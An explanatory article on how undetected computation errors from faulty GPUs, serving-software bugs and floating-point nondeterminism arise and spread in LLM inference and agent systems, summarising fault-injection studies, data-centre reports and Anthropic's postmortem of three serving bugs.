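# Undetected computation errors in LLM agents and multi-agent systems: how they spread and how they are found

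## What counts as an undetected computation error

An undetected computation error is a wrong result that a computer system produces and then uses without any sign of trouble, such as a crash, a warning or garbled output. Engineers knew about the problem long before the current wave of AI. Google, Meta and Alibaba have all found processors in their data centres that miscalculate without reporting a fault (Tung, Huang and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026).

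Undetected computation errors have more places to start and more ways to spread in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent is a program that runs a model repeatedly, turns its output into actions such as database queries or purchases, and feeds the results back to the model. One task can depend on dozens of model runs, each building on the results of earlier ones.

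Suppose a retailer uses two agents to restock a product. The first agent queries a sales table, finds revenue of $400,000 in the first quarter and $460,000 in the second, computes a growth rate of 15% and sends that figure to the second agent. The second agent raises the usual order of 1,000 units by 15% and sends the supplier an order for 1,150. The growth rate could go wrong in at least four places without anyone noticing:

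- A faulty circuit in the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model gets one multiplication wrong, and the model writes 51% instead of 15%.
- A bug in the serving software, the program that loads the model and feeds it requests, cuts part of the table out of the calculation, and the model writes 8%.
- Chip and software work perfectly, but the model divides the $60,000 increase by the second quarter's revenue instead of the first's and writes 13%.
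- The database tool returns an old copy of the table, in which first-quarter revenue stands at $368,000. The model's arithmetic is right, and it writes 25%.

Each time, the second agent receives a well-formed percentage and places an order.

### How a model produces an answer

Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. The software splits the input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by the model's fixed weights and, in an operation called attention, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

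After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. The logit is *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the final list of activations and *w* and *b* are the stored weights and offset for that token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-service case with two activations instead of thousands, *h* = (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the customer's order has weights (2.0, 1.0) and no offset, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the four logits into probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

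The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding, which users select by setting the "temperature" to zero, always picks the token with the highest logit. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, using a pseudo-random number generator that gives the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, or seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current serving software samples by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so two runs with the same seed and text can pick different tokens only if their logits differ.

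Inference has two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decode, it takes the newest token, produces the next one, and repeats until the answer is complete. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software keeps a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results ("keys" and "values") that attention needs for each earlier token. In the retailer's case, the model processes the sales table during prefill and produces the digits of the growth rate during decode. Huang, Di and Li (2026) point out in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that a fault during prefill mainly damages the cached context, on which every later token depends, while a fault at the first output token directly alters the start of the answer.

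### Agents and tool calls

An agent runs this process inside a second loop. Its program gives the model instructions and a task. The model either answers or produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed up to ten rounds of this cycle in its experiments. A multi-agent system connects several such loops, so that one agent's output becomes part of another's input.

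In the loop, small differences in text can have large effects. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" with one that selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but return different data, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that data.

### Execution errors and content errors

An execution error occurs when faulty hardware, a software bug or a wrong configuration keeps the machine from carrying out the specified computation. The specification determines the correct activations and logits, whether or not the final answer is true. The natural check is therefore to compare the run with a reference run, which is a trusted execution of the same computation.

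A content error occurs when the model runs as specified and its answer or decision is still wrong. A reference run would repeat the mistake, so someone has to compare the answer with the facts to find it. Either kind of error is silent if it produces no exception, warning or malformed output.

| Where the retailer's error starts | Growth rate sent | Kind of error | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
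| Faulty chip | 51% | Execution | Same inference on a sound chip |
| Bug in the serving software | 8% | Execution | Same inference on trusted software |
| Model divides by the wrong quarter | 13% | Content | Correct calculation from the table |
| Database returns an old table | 25% | Content | Current sales records |

The error in the last row counts as a content error because the model processed bad data correctly, and rerunning the model would give 25% again. But the database itself may well have had an execution error, in which case rerunning the query on a sound system would reveal it.

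The two kinds are hard to tell apart from the answer alone. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model's answers to one question on two pieces of software. The question asked for the total price of two subs at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, plus a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On the reference software, the model added the items to $20 and reached the correct total of $29. On a faulty version of vLLM, a popular serving program, it priced all three items correctly, but then added "15 + 15 + 15 = 45" and gave a total of $100. The cause was a mistake in how the software applied attention, although the output looked like a weak model's arithmetic error. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

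### What becomes of an error

Many errors do no damage. Tung and colleagues sort hardware faults by outcome, following the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A fault is benign, or masked, if the program's output stays the same. Protective circuits may correct a fault, or may detect it but be unable to repair it. If the output is wrong and nothing reported a problem, the result is silent data corruption (SDC).

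In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each outcome occurs in LLM inference by flipping randomly chosen bits while a GPU ran six small models. With one flipped bit per run, 21.7% of runs on average either crashed or produced different output, and the other 78.3% masked the fault. With eight flipped bits, that first share rose to 85.6%, largely because more runs crashed. The toy example above suggests one reason masking is so common. Under greedy decoding, an error could lower the winning logit from 2.5 to 1.4 and the same token would still win.

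A crash or an impossible value makes an error easy to notice, but impossible values are rare. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU, only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the two cases that software can easily screen for. Nearly all the rest were zeros or ordinary-looking numbers.

Chai and colleagues follow hardware researchers' standard definition, under which any changed token is silent corruption. This definition counts "sales grew 15%" in place of "growth was 15%" as a corrupted output, though both lead to the same order for 1,150 units. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped bits in the KV cache of an 8-billion-parameter model and measured how often a changed answer was also wrong. For one type of flip, only 2.3% of the changes to previously correct programming answers made the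 answer wrong, compared with 59% for trivia questions, probably because a short factual answer leaves little room to say the same thing differently. The outcomes that matter for an agent are therefore masked, detected, silent but harmless, and silent and harmful, and counting changed tokens is not enough to distinguish the last two.

### Why running it twice does not settle the matter

The standard defence against silent corruption is to do the computation twice and compare the results. According to Tung and colleagues, this takes double the computing to detect an error and triple to correct one. For LLMs, the comparison is also difficult because two error-free runs often produce different outputs.

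The reason lies in how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits, and round after every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the total, so that (a + b) + c ≠ a + (b + c). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format in common use for LLMs. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can only represent steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Now add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders:

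- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 = 1.0 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1.0.

The two calculations give different totals, though neither contains a fault. The two small numbers sum to just over half a step, so adding them together first rounds the total up, while adding them one at a time leaves it unchanged.

Every logit is the result of many such sums, and on a shared server the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The server processes users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch varies. For a small batch, the GPU's routines may split a long sum between several units and then combine the parts. For a large one, they may compute each sum on a single unit. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on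 how many other people are sending requests. A common explanation had been that a GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, but he showed that this is mostly irrelevant, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical bits every time.

He tested the effect with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A thousand runs of 1,000 tokens each gave 80 different answers, although greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a check that flagged this mismatch would not have found a wrong answer. All 1,000 answers were identical when the model ran with routines that keep the order of addition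 fixed.

Tiny numerical differences change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a single changed token can make the rest of the output differ. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued different texts from that point. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and had almost no matching stretches after it. Comparing two answers word by word is therefore nearly useless past the first mismatch.

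Moving the second run to another machine introduces further differences. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, trace them to software libraries that use different routines, which add numbers in different orders, for each type of GPU. They also found that one model's template inserted the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. That alone produced up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs that would otherwise have matched.

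How much this matters depends on the task. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that changing the batch, without any fault, altered 11% of programming answers but made none of them wrong. On a harder multiple-choice test, it turned 1.5% of items wrong. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, 4 of 12 test settings with greedy decoding gave more than one answer over 20 identical calls when the server had other traffic, but the answers differed only in wording and the medical orders stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues found much larger effects on competition mathematics, where a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

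A small difference in an agent's wording can affect whether it completes its task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two greedy runs of a coding agent on the same software bug. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Nothing suggests that a chip or a program malfunctioned in either run.

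A mismatch between two runs is therefore weak evidence of an execution error, and a match is weak evidence that there was none, because both runs can contain the same error. The retailer's model may well divide by the wrong quarter both times, a bug in the serving software will usually affect both runs, and a permanently faulty chip can make the same mistake twice. A useful comparison needs a reference run that does not share the suspected fault and some idea of how much healthy runs differ. That difference is small if the runs are compared one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues had a second machine process a finished answer and work out which token it would have picked at each position, given the same preceding text and seed. More than 98% of the tokens matched.

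## Faulty chips and serving software as sources of error

Engineers easily mistake a faulty chip for a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks searching the code for errors when the cause was a defective GPU.

### How a chip produces a wrong value

Hardware errors have three main origins. A manufacturing defect can leave a circuit that miscalculates only under certain conditions, such as a particular temperature, voltage or pattern of input data. Ageing can damage a circuit that used to work. A transient fault, for example from cosmic radiation, can flip a bit once without damaging the chip. In all three cases, the circuit can still produce a wrong number on time, and the next instruction uses it.

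Ageing seems to be the main problem in AI data centres. Zheng and colleagues found that 25% of ByteDance's defective GPUs first went wrong in tests before deployment, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once errors began, they usually became more frequent. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that long periods of heavy computation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits. In a second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) could reproduce every detected corruption on the GPU where it had occurred, so none was a one-off error caused by radiation. One of these GPUs passed all its tests after a reboot and failed again a month later.

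Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory (ECC), but it does little against computation errors. The memory stores each number with a few check bits calculated from it. When the chip reads the number back, it recalculates the check bits and can repair a flipped bit. This protects stored numbers from changing, but it doesn't check whether they were computed correctly. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 46, the memory stores 46 with matching check bits, so no error is detected when it is read back. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that error correction for on-chip memory and parity checks for networks leave other parts of the chip unprotected.

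The ByteDance studies fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between a GPU's ECC error count and its wrong results, and a faulty GPU's clock speed, temperature and status registers looked the same as a healthy one's. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single execution unit, whose matrix circuit gave wrong results while its vector circuit handled the same inputs correctly. They found no corruption from network links, which have several layers of checks. ECC can miss errors even in memory, as in one case where a stored value changed by one bit and the protection did not react.

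Real faulty chips, like the simulated ones, can produce values that look reasonable. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested faulty GPUs on matrix multiplications with inputs chosen so that every correct result and partial sum was a whole number the chip could store exactly. A faulty GPU returned 405,613.25 instead of 405,760. Rounding cannot produce that fraction, so the chip must have miscalculated. But the result is only 0.04% off, and software that screens for infinities and "not a number" (NaN) values would let it through.

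Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. University of Toronto researchers did so in the memory of Nvidia GPUs despite error correction, according to *GPUThor угрожает системам с графическими процессорами Nvidia* (Открытые системы, 2026). *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, CNN, October 2026) reports on research in which hacked hardware made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

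### How common faulty chips are

Meta reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices. The industry had previously reduced bit flips from transient faults to one per million devices, and Meta links the increase to the denser circuits of AI chips. Meta does not say how many devices or what period either figure covers, and the two figures count different kinds of fault. The rate of one per thousand is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

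The most reliable count comes from Lei and colleagues, who ran checks inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the checks covered only a sample of some operations and missed one faulty GPU that other tests found. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

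*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures from other companies. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. This figure excludes errors that didn't stop the job, which made up most of ByteDance's cases. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training Gemini. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta had to resolve on its new AMD GPUs but gives no rate.

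These figures all come from training clusters and count incidents or faulty devices. They cannot be converted into a share of wrong answers, because defective GPUs vary widely in how often they produce wrong results. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had exposed each GPU as defective, the share of wrong results ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million.

### Finding the faulty machines

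Meta looks for faulty processors with three systems:

- Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade. It covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.
- Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside the machine's normal work and covers the fleet in days.
- Hardware Sentinel runs no tests. It analyses the exceptions that programs raise and looks for patterns that point to a particular processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%.

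A test run while a machine is in production must be short enough not to slow the machine's work. Taking the machine out of production allows tests that run for minutes and put more strain on the chip, but this lengthens every maintenance job, and a chip can still become faulty the day after it passes.

In an earlier article about CPUs, Meta compared the two approaches when machines had an out-of-production test every 180 days on average. Within 15 days, Ripple found 70% of the faults that out-of-production testing took about six months to find. Meta writes that only the out-of-production tests could detect the other 30%, although its table lists 23% for those tests and 7% for Ripple. Meta uses both approaches because Ripple's short tests find most faults sooner, while the longer out-of-production tests find faults that the short ones miss.

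Detection rates are lower for GPUs. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, standard hardware diagnostics found 30% of the defective GPUs and a popular stress test, GPU-Burn, found 20%. Hardware Sentinel, which did well at Meta, found 17.5%, because the damage has usually happened by the time a GPU's logs show anything abnormal. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines known to be faulty and caught two. Earlier work had put the detection rate at about 70%. The rate was lower here probably because the eight machines had passed stress tests before entering service, which left only faults that are hard to detect.

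Generic tests miss many faults because those faults appear only with particular data. In one case from Lei and colleagues, a matrix multiplication failed only when the inputs lay in certain numerical ranges. When they repeated it 920,000 times, the GPU occasionally returned one of just three wrong results: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰.

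Repeating a whole job is no more reliable. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that ByteDance started ten times from the same saved state. The first two runs showed a sudden jump in training error, the next two ran normally, and the fifth and sixth failed again at different points. Recording more intermediate values can also hide a fault. When the engineers did this on two defective GPUs, the error rate fell, probably because the recording changed the timing inside the chip. ByteDance now replays the exact workload that raised suspicion on both suspect and healthy machines, and had identified 40 defective GPUs this way by the time the study appeared.

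### What a faulty machine does to a model

Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained identical models on each of these machines and on a healthy one at the same time. Their compiler, which turns code into chip instructions, fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the hardware. To measure how often single calculations went wrong, they compared the two machines' values after each part of each layer, then overwrote the defective machine's values with the healthy ones so that errors could not build up.

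Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst one, 2.9% of the attention outputs were wrong during the forward pass, the part of training that resembles ordinary inference. On several others, fewer than one in 100 million were wrong, and three machines made no errors in this experiment. Some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value, but the errors' combined effect on a single training step was small, at most 5.1% of the size of the correct update.

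Over a longer run, the training error on the defective machines stayed almost identical to that on the healthy one, even as the models' weights drifted apart. Monitoring the training error alone would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the model from the healthy machine, which scored 90.8% on one reading-comprehension test. One machine's model scored zero on that test because its training error jumped too late in fine-tuning for the model to recover. In the first experiment, this machine had corrupted fewer than two in a billion attention outputs in the forward pass. The machine with 2.9% wrong outputs produced a model that scored 90.6%, so a chip's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

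These results concern training, where an error can permanently change the weights but later steps can also compensate for it. During inference the weights stay fixed, so a temporary arithmetic error affects only the answer being generated. The counts of wrong forward-pass outputs therefore apply to deployed models better than the accuracy scores do.

Yi and colleagues tested agents directly, first by running the agent's own model on two classes of faulty GPU. These errors were not silent, since all 220 requests on one class and all 240 on the other triggered vLLM's warning for NaN values, and the agent completed no tool calls.

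The researchers used faulty GPUs to compute relevance scores for a document search tool, then gave the scores, with their silent errors, to agents running on healthy hardware. They picked 27 test cases in which the faulty scores had changed the top ten search results. In three of these cases with one model and four with another, the agent consistently cited different evidence but reached the same verdict. In cases not selected this way, the faulty scores had no more effect than ordinary variation between runs. The effect was modest, but an agent can still receive wrong numbers from a faulty chip when its own model runs on a healthy one.

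### Bugs in serving software

Software bugs can produce the same symptoms as faulty chips. Lei and colleagues' system once raised an alarm that looked exactly like one caused by a chip fault, but the cause was a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

In *Ekka*, Gu and colleagues surveyed such bugs in vLLM and SGLang, another popular open-source serving program. They searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", then removed irrelevant matches by hand. This left 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. They analysed the 70 that developers had resolved and used unresolved ones to test their diagnosis method, which compares a model's activations with those from trusted software.

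The most common symptom, at 44%, was a lower benchmark score with output that still looked normal. Other bugs produced gibberish, endless repetition or different answers to the same input. Some broke the structured text of tool calls, which matters most for agents. The causes lay all over the software:

- 31% were in the serving program's general machinery, for example in how it schedules work.
- 26% were in its version of a particular model, including wrong settings and prompt templates.
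- 25% were in the low-level routines that run on the GPU.
- 19% involved no logical mistake at all, only rounding errors that had grown too large.

| Software and model | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Gemma 3 | Lower benchmark scores | A limit on attention applied to every layer |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 (a later bug) | Lower scores on school mathematics | Missing token at the start of the text |
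| vLLM, Llama 4 | Lower scores when several GPUs shared the model | Mismatched dimensions in a step that rescales activations |
| SGLang, Qwen3.5-4B | Wrong results when two GPUs each held some of the layers | Second GPU never loaded the weights that produce the logits |

The first of these bugs caused the $100 sandwich order. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has some layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens and others that attend to the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, dropped by nearly 30% without any warning.

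The survey is good evidence of which kinds of bug occur, but it does not give a rate per request. It covers only errors that users noticed and reported in words that matched the search. Other errors remained in the software. Gu and colleagues diagnosed four more in a month, and the developers confirmed all four.

### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic has published much better data on how many users a serving bug can reach. The company runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

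The first began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could handle inputs of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The errors were unevenly spread because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. This is particularly bad for an agent that sends many requests in a row. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic does not give the share of answers that were worse as a result.

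The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

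The third bug could make the most probable token disappear. In the customer-service example, this would remove the 64% option of looking up the order and leave escalating the case, at 20%, as the favourite. The story goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the top token at temperature zero. The cause was a mismatch in precision:

1. The model calculated token probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format.
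2. The TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps. To save time, the compiler could convert some operations to FP32, and a default setting allowed this.
3. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore be working at different precisions. Take two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4004. In FP32 the first is clearly ahead, but BF16 rounds both to about 0.4004, which makes a tie.
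4. When the operations disagreed about which token was on top, that token sometimes dropped out of the selection altogether.

Anthropic added a workaround in December and later found this cause. On 26 August 2025, it deployed a rewrite of the selection code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. It was supposed to be inexact only about unlikely tokens, where mistakes hardly matter. A compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched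 on.

Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which had become fast enough to use.

All three bugs got past Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a single bad token mid-task may not change the final score. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small drop in quality is hard to tell from chance. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and together these symptoms looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that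 day's routine server change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where they can catch requests sent to the wrong server.

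## How a fault spreads inside one inference and how arithmetic checks catch it

A faulty chip or a serving bug first affects an inference by producing a wrong number. Most wrong numbers never change the answer. Whether one does depends on how large the error is, where in the model it occurs, and how long the software keeps using the wrong number.

### From a flipped bit to a different token

A number in BF16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the significant digits and the exponent sets the scale, as in scientific notation but with powers of two. In the customer-service example, the token for looking up the order won with a logit of 2.5, and escalating the case came second with 1.35. If a fault flips one bit of the winning logit, the outcome depends on the bit:

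| Flipped bit | New logit | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 2.516 | Look up the order |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 2.0 | Look up the order |
| Lowest exponent bit | 5.0 | Look up the order |
| Sign bit | −2.5 | Escalate the case |
| Highest exponent bit | Almost 0 | Escalate the case |

Flipping the highest exponent bit can also make a number enormous. Turning an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, and turning it from 1 to 0 shrinks it (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). The highest bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, so flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. Chai and colleagues recorded a flip of this bit that turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

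Most faults strike long before the logits. Suppose the chip gets one number wrong in an early layer while the retailer's model is reading the sales table. The error then travels as follows:

1. The layer adds its output, including the wrong number, to the list of activations for that token.
2. The next layer normalises the list, which means that it divides every entry by the list's typical size.
3. A matrix multiplication combines all the entries, so the error reaches every entry of the result, usually in diluted form.
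4. Attention carries the error to later positions in the text, and the KV cache stores the damaged keys and values.
5. After the last layer, the error shifts the logits. Under greedy decoding, a different token wins only if the shift is larger than the gap between the top two.

Normalisation shrinks a huge value but can also shrink the correct values around it. If an error turns the list (1, −2, 2, 1) into (1000, −2, 2, 1), dividing by the typical size of about 500 leaves the last three entries close to zero. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) cites a finding from *ReaLM* (2025) that the parts of a model just before a normalisation step are much more sensitive to errors for this reason.

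### Temporary and lasting damage

A wrong activation affects one pass through the model, while a flipped bit in the KV cache affects the rest of the conversation. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every pass for every user until the software reloads the weights.

Even a brief activation error can have lasting effects if it changes a token or gets into the key-value cache. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) switched off the cache so that the model recomputed all keys and values at every step. Fewer of their injected faults then changed the output.

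A cache error can also spread between conversations. When many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM computes the keys and values for those instructions once, and every request reads the same copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in this shared copy. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the text often changed but almost always stayed coherent. One answer suggested "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" as the name of an atom instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium". Only answers to requests with the same instructions changed, but the effect did not fade over the next 100 requests.

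In their later study, Yamamoto and Matsuura examined which answers such a flip makes wrong. They first asked each question 16 times without a fault, using random sampling. In a set of trivia questions, 11% drew at least one wrong answer, and every answer that a flipped bit later made wrong came from these questions. The fault mostly changed answers that were already uncertain, so the resulting mistakes looked like the model's ordinary ones. In another test, the shared instructions forbade medical advice, but 11 of 30 flips led the model to decline a request properly and then make a medical claim anyway.

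### Where one flipped bit does the most damage

Huang and colleagues compared faults using LLMFI, a tool that flips a bit at a chosen point in an inference. They tested three open models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, on 13 tasks, seven in reasoning and two each in multilingual understanding, mathematics and programming. In each trial, they flipped one bit, either in an activation the chip had just computed or in a weight it was about to use. They repeated every question ten times with the fault in random places.

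The models have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are small and old by current standards. Every trial contained a fault. The results therefore show which faults are worse than others, but not how often a current model gives wrong answers.

LLMFI treats the first output token as a stage of its own, between prefill and the rest of decode. The table gives the average loss of accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, on four of the tasks:

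| Task | Activation: prefill | Activation: first token | Activation: decode | Weight: prefill | Weight: first token | Weight: decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

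Average losses in the study were largest on BoolQ and HumanEval. Some individual models lost more than the average, such as Gemma, which lost 5.3 points on HumanEval.

For a yes/no or multiple-choice question, the first token is the answer, so an activation error can change the answer only if it occurs while the model is computing that token. For a program or a worked solution, a flipped bit in a weight does more harm than one in an activation because the faulty weight keeps distorting every later token.

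The low figures for decode probably understate the danger. Huang and colleagues put the fault in one random step and, on HumanEval, allowed up to 512 tokens, so many of the faults came after a short program had ended. When they chose the step, the model recovered less often from early errors than from later ones. For one mathematics problem, they tested every fourth step from 4 to 64 with 100 faults each. Faults at most steps left almost all the answers correct, but faults at two of the steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that such steps produce the numbers used in the calculation. If an agent reasons before it acts, its critical tokens, such as the digits of an order quantity, may well be in the middle of its output too.

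Flips in the KV cache did less harm than flips in the weights. On ARC, they lowered accuracy by between 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi. But the effect varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Phi answered 82.5% of questions correctly with a fault in the cache of layer 8, and 73.3% with one in layer 9.

#### Layers that dampen or amplify an error

Activation errors at the first token lowered accuracy most when they occurred in the last three or four layers. On ARC, Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any one of its first 29 layers, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. An error in the last layers passes through far fewer steps that could dampen it before it reaches the logits.

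The differences between operations within a layer were larger. Each layer widens the list of activations, in Phi's case from 3,072 entries to 16,384, and then narrows it again. In the last layer, errors did the least damage in the output of the widening multiplication and the most in the output of the narrowing one, where they lowered Phi's BoolQ score by about 7 points and the other two models' scores by about 10 each.

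Huang and colleagues explain that widening spreads an error over more numbers, which averages it out, while narrowing concentrates it. The order of the two operations may also account for part of the gap. The narrowing multiplication comes last in the layer, so little computation remains between its output and the logits. An error in the wide list still has to pass through the narrowing step, where it is one of 16,384 entries.

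#### Number formats, experts and double flips

The experiments used FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit during prefill cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80% or higher. Flipping that highest bit changes a number by a factor of 65,536. BF16 has eight exponent bits, so the same flip changes a number by a factor of 2¹²⁸, and it was the least robust format tested. Integers were the most robust, followed by FP16 and FP32. An integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most half the format's range.

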